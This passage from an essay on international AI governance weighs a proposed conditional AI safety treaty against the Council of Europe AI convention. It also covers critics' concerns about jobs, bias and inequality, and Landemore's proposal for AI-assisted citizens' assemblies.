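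On 29 September 2026, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and other executives signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. Earlier that month, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on technology companies that say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He gave the example of OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments had not yet required, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents.

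This is good evidence against voluntary promises, but weaker evidence against a conditional treaty, whose compulsory audits are the kind of rule Bores accuses OpenAI of resisting. A company could still use the treaty to improve its image, and cite its approval by an AI safety institute in a discrimination case. Drafters could prevent this with a clause stating that passing a treaty audit is no defence under any other law.

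The digital rights group Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, distrusts AI companies but takes the warning seriously. In its *Statement* (2026), director Evan Greer calls for strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm.

### What the treaty leaves out

Scholefield and colleagues leave jobs, inequality and the environment out of their treaty. They acknowledge that these problems are important, but say that the proposals they reviewed do not apply directly to them. This explanation is reasonable, because a test for loss of control cannot measure how many translators will lose their jobs. But those proposals were mostly written by people worried about catastrophe, so the exclusion reflects priorities those people had already chosen.

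Bias is a less clear case. Scholefield and colleagues count it among the possible malfunctions of advanced AI, and their institutes would have to consider every kind of malfunction when judging whether a risk is acceptable. An institute could therefore object to a seriously discriminatory model. But it would seldom review the systems that ethics scholars write about, because software that ranks job applicants or matches faces for the police usually needs far less training compute than a frontier model and so would fall below the threshold.

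The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, covers uses of AI systems that may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, instead of setting a compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

| | Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Council of Europe convention |
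|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the rules | Training compute | Possible interference with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Stage it mainly covers | Development | Use, with most research before release left out |
| Military systems | Included | National defence left out |
| Private companies | Audits and reports for large developers | Each state chooses how to address their risks |
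| People who suffer harm | No remedy | Ways to complain and to challenge decisions |
| Strictest measure | Pause on a dangerous model | States must consider bans or moratoriums on uses that violate rights |

Unlike the treaty, the convention would help someone whom an algorithm wrongly refused a benefit. But it would probably have done little about an unreleased model until tests of that model put other people's rights at risk. Its focus on human rights also leaves out some of what the critics want, since it has no article on job losses or on the electricity that data centres use. Its lighter duties on companies were one of the concessions made to get the United States and others to sign. China did not take part in the negotiations.

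The two agreements could therefore coexist, but a state that signed both would still need enough staff and money to run them.

### Audits, incident reports and a narrow text

Treaty advocates reply that many of the measures they propose would help address both present harms and catastrophic risks. An auditor who checks whether a company's managers take risk seriously may find that they ignored complaints about discrimination as well as warnings about hacking. Incident reports are even more useful for both purposes. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to be required to report harm caused by AI, and citizens to have a way to report it, even if the harm is not catastrophic. A database of these reports would help a lawyer handling a wrongful arrest case as much as an institute looking for early signs of danger.

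But the provisions they list for the treaty itself omit incident reporting, which appears instead among the preparatory measures. Advocates who want to rely on this reply should move it into the treaty text. The ethics scholars also want transparency, but institutes have good reasons to keep detailed test results from rival developers and criminals. Results on bias and working conditions carry little of that risk, so the institutes could publish those and restrict the rest.

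A July 2026 plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), offers another answer to the objection. According to the plan, spreading AI development over a decade or so would ease massive job loss and the concentration of power, as well as the danger of losing control of AI. Slower change gives workers longer to retrain, but it would do little for content moderators whose conditions are already bad.

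The other reply is that states find a narrow treaty easier to agree on. A treaty that also covered wages, carbon emissions and police surveillance would give every government a reason to refuse. The nuclear test-ban talks support this. By July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators had tried for almost five years to agree on a ban on all tests, without success. They then dropped underground tests from the proposed ban and reached agreement in under two weeks.

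The history of nuclear test bans also supports the critics. Much of the public protest had been about radioactive fallout, and it faded after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. Underground testing went on for decades, and states did not adopt a complete ban until 1996. A narrow AI treaty could likewise weaken the political pressure for action and leave labour and inequality for a later agreement that never comes. Including in the treaty a timetable for talks on those subjects, as Villalobos and Maas suggest for framework conventions, would reduce that danger.

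### A citizens' assembly for AI

None of these replies addresses the claim that the wrong people are choosing the priorities. Companies, safety researchers and ethics scholars can all say what they fear most, but nobody elected them to choose priorities for everyone else. The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes this point in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published by Noema in August 2026. She is discussing a statement by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, who called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act and mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

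Landemore would ideally hold in-person deliberations around the world. Because time may be short, she proposes three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots, which reach around a billion people, to ask the public what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models turn the answers into an interim draft within months, with results by region so that disagreements stay visible.
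2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct it.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and send the results to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the draft. The United Nations would convene it.

There are small precedents for consulting the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project worked with about 1,000 Americans to draw up principles for a model, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. In 2022 Meta held online deliberations about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries.

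Landemore admits that chatbot users do not represent humanity, and that the models' own values would influence the summary. She cites an *Economist* investigation that found the values of frontier models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries of the World Values Survey. The first stage poses a more awkward problem for the ethics scholars, because it would put the companies they distrust in charge of asking the questions. Landemore relies on the later stages and on the UN to remove the process from the companies' control. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that democratic institutions can yet govern deliberation that depends on AI.

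The final document would not bind states as a treaty does. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners invoke. Much depends on what governments promise beforehand, as two of the national assemblies she mentions show. Ireland put its assembly's recommendation on abortion to a referendum in 2018, which led to a change in the constitution. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate convention's proposals without a filter, then dropped or weakened many of them.

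An assembly's members could reasonably decide whether a treaty should cover jobs and inequality and how much risk is acceptable, a number that Barten borrowed from nuclear reactors, but they could not work out whether a test detects deception. If they shared the views of Hoes and Gilardi's participants, they might well put present harms first, and advocates of a narrow treaty would then have to persuade them or change the text.
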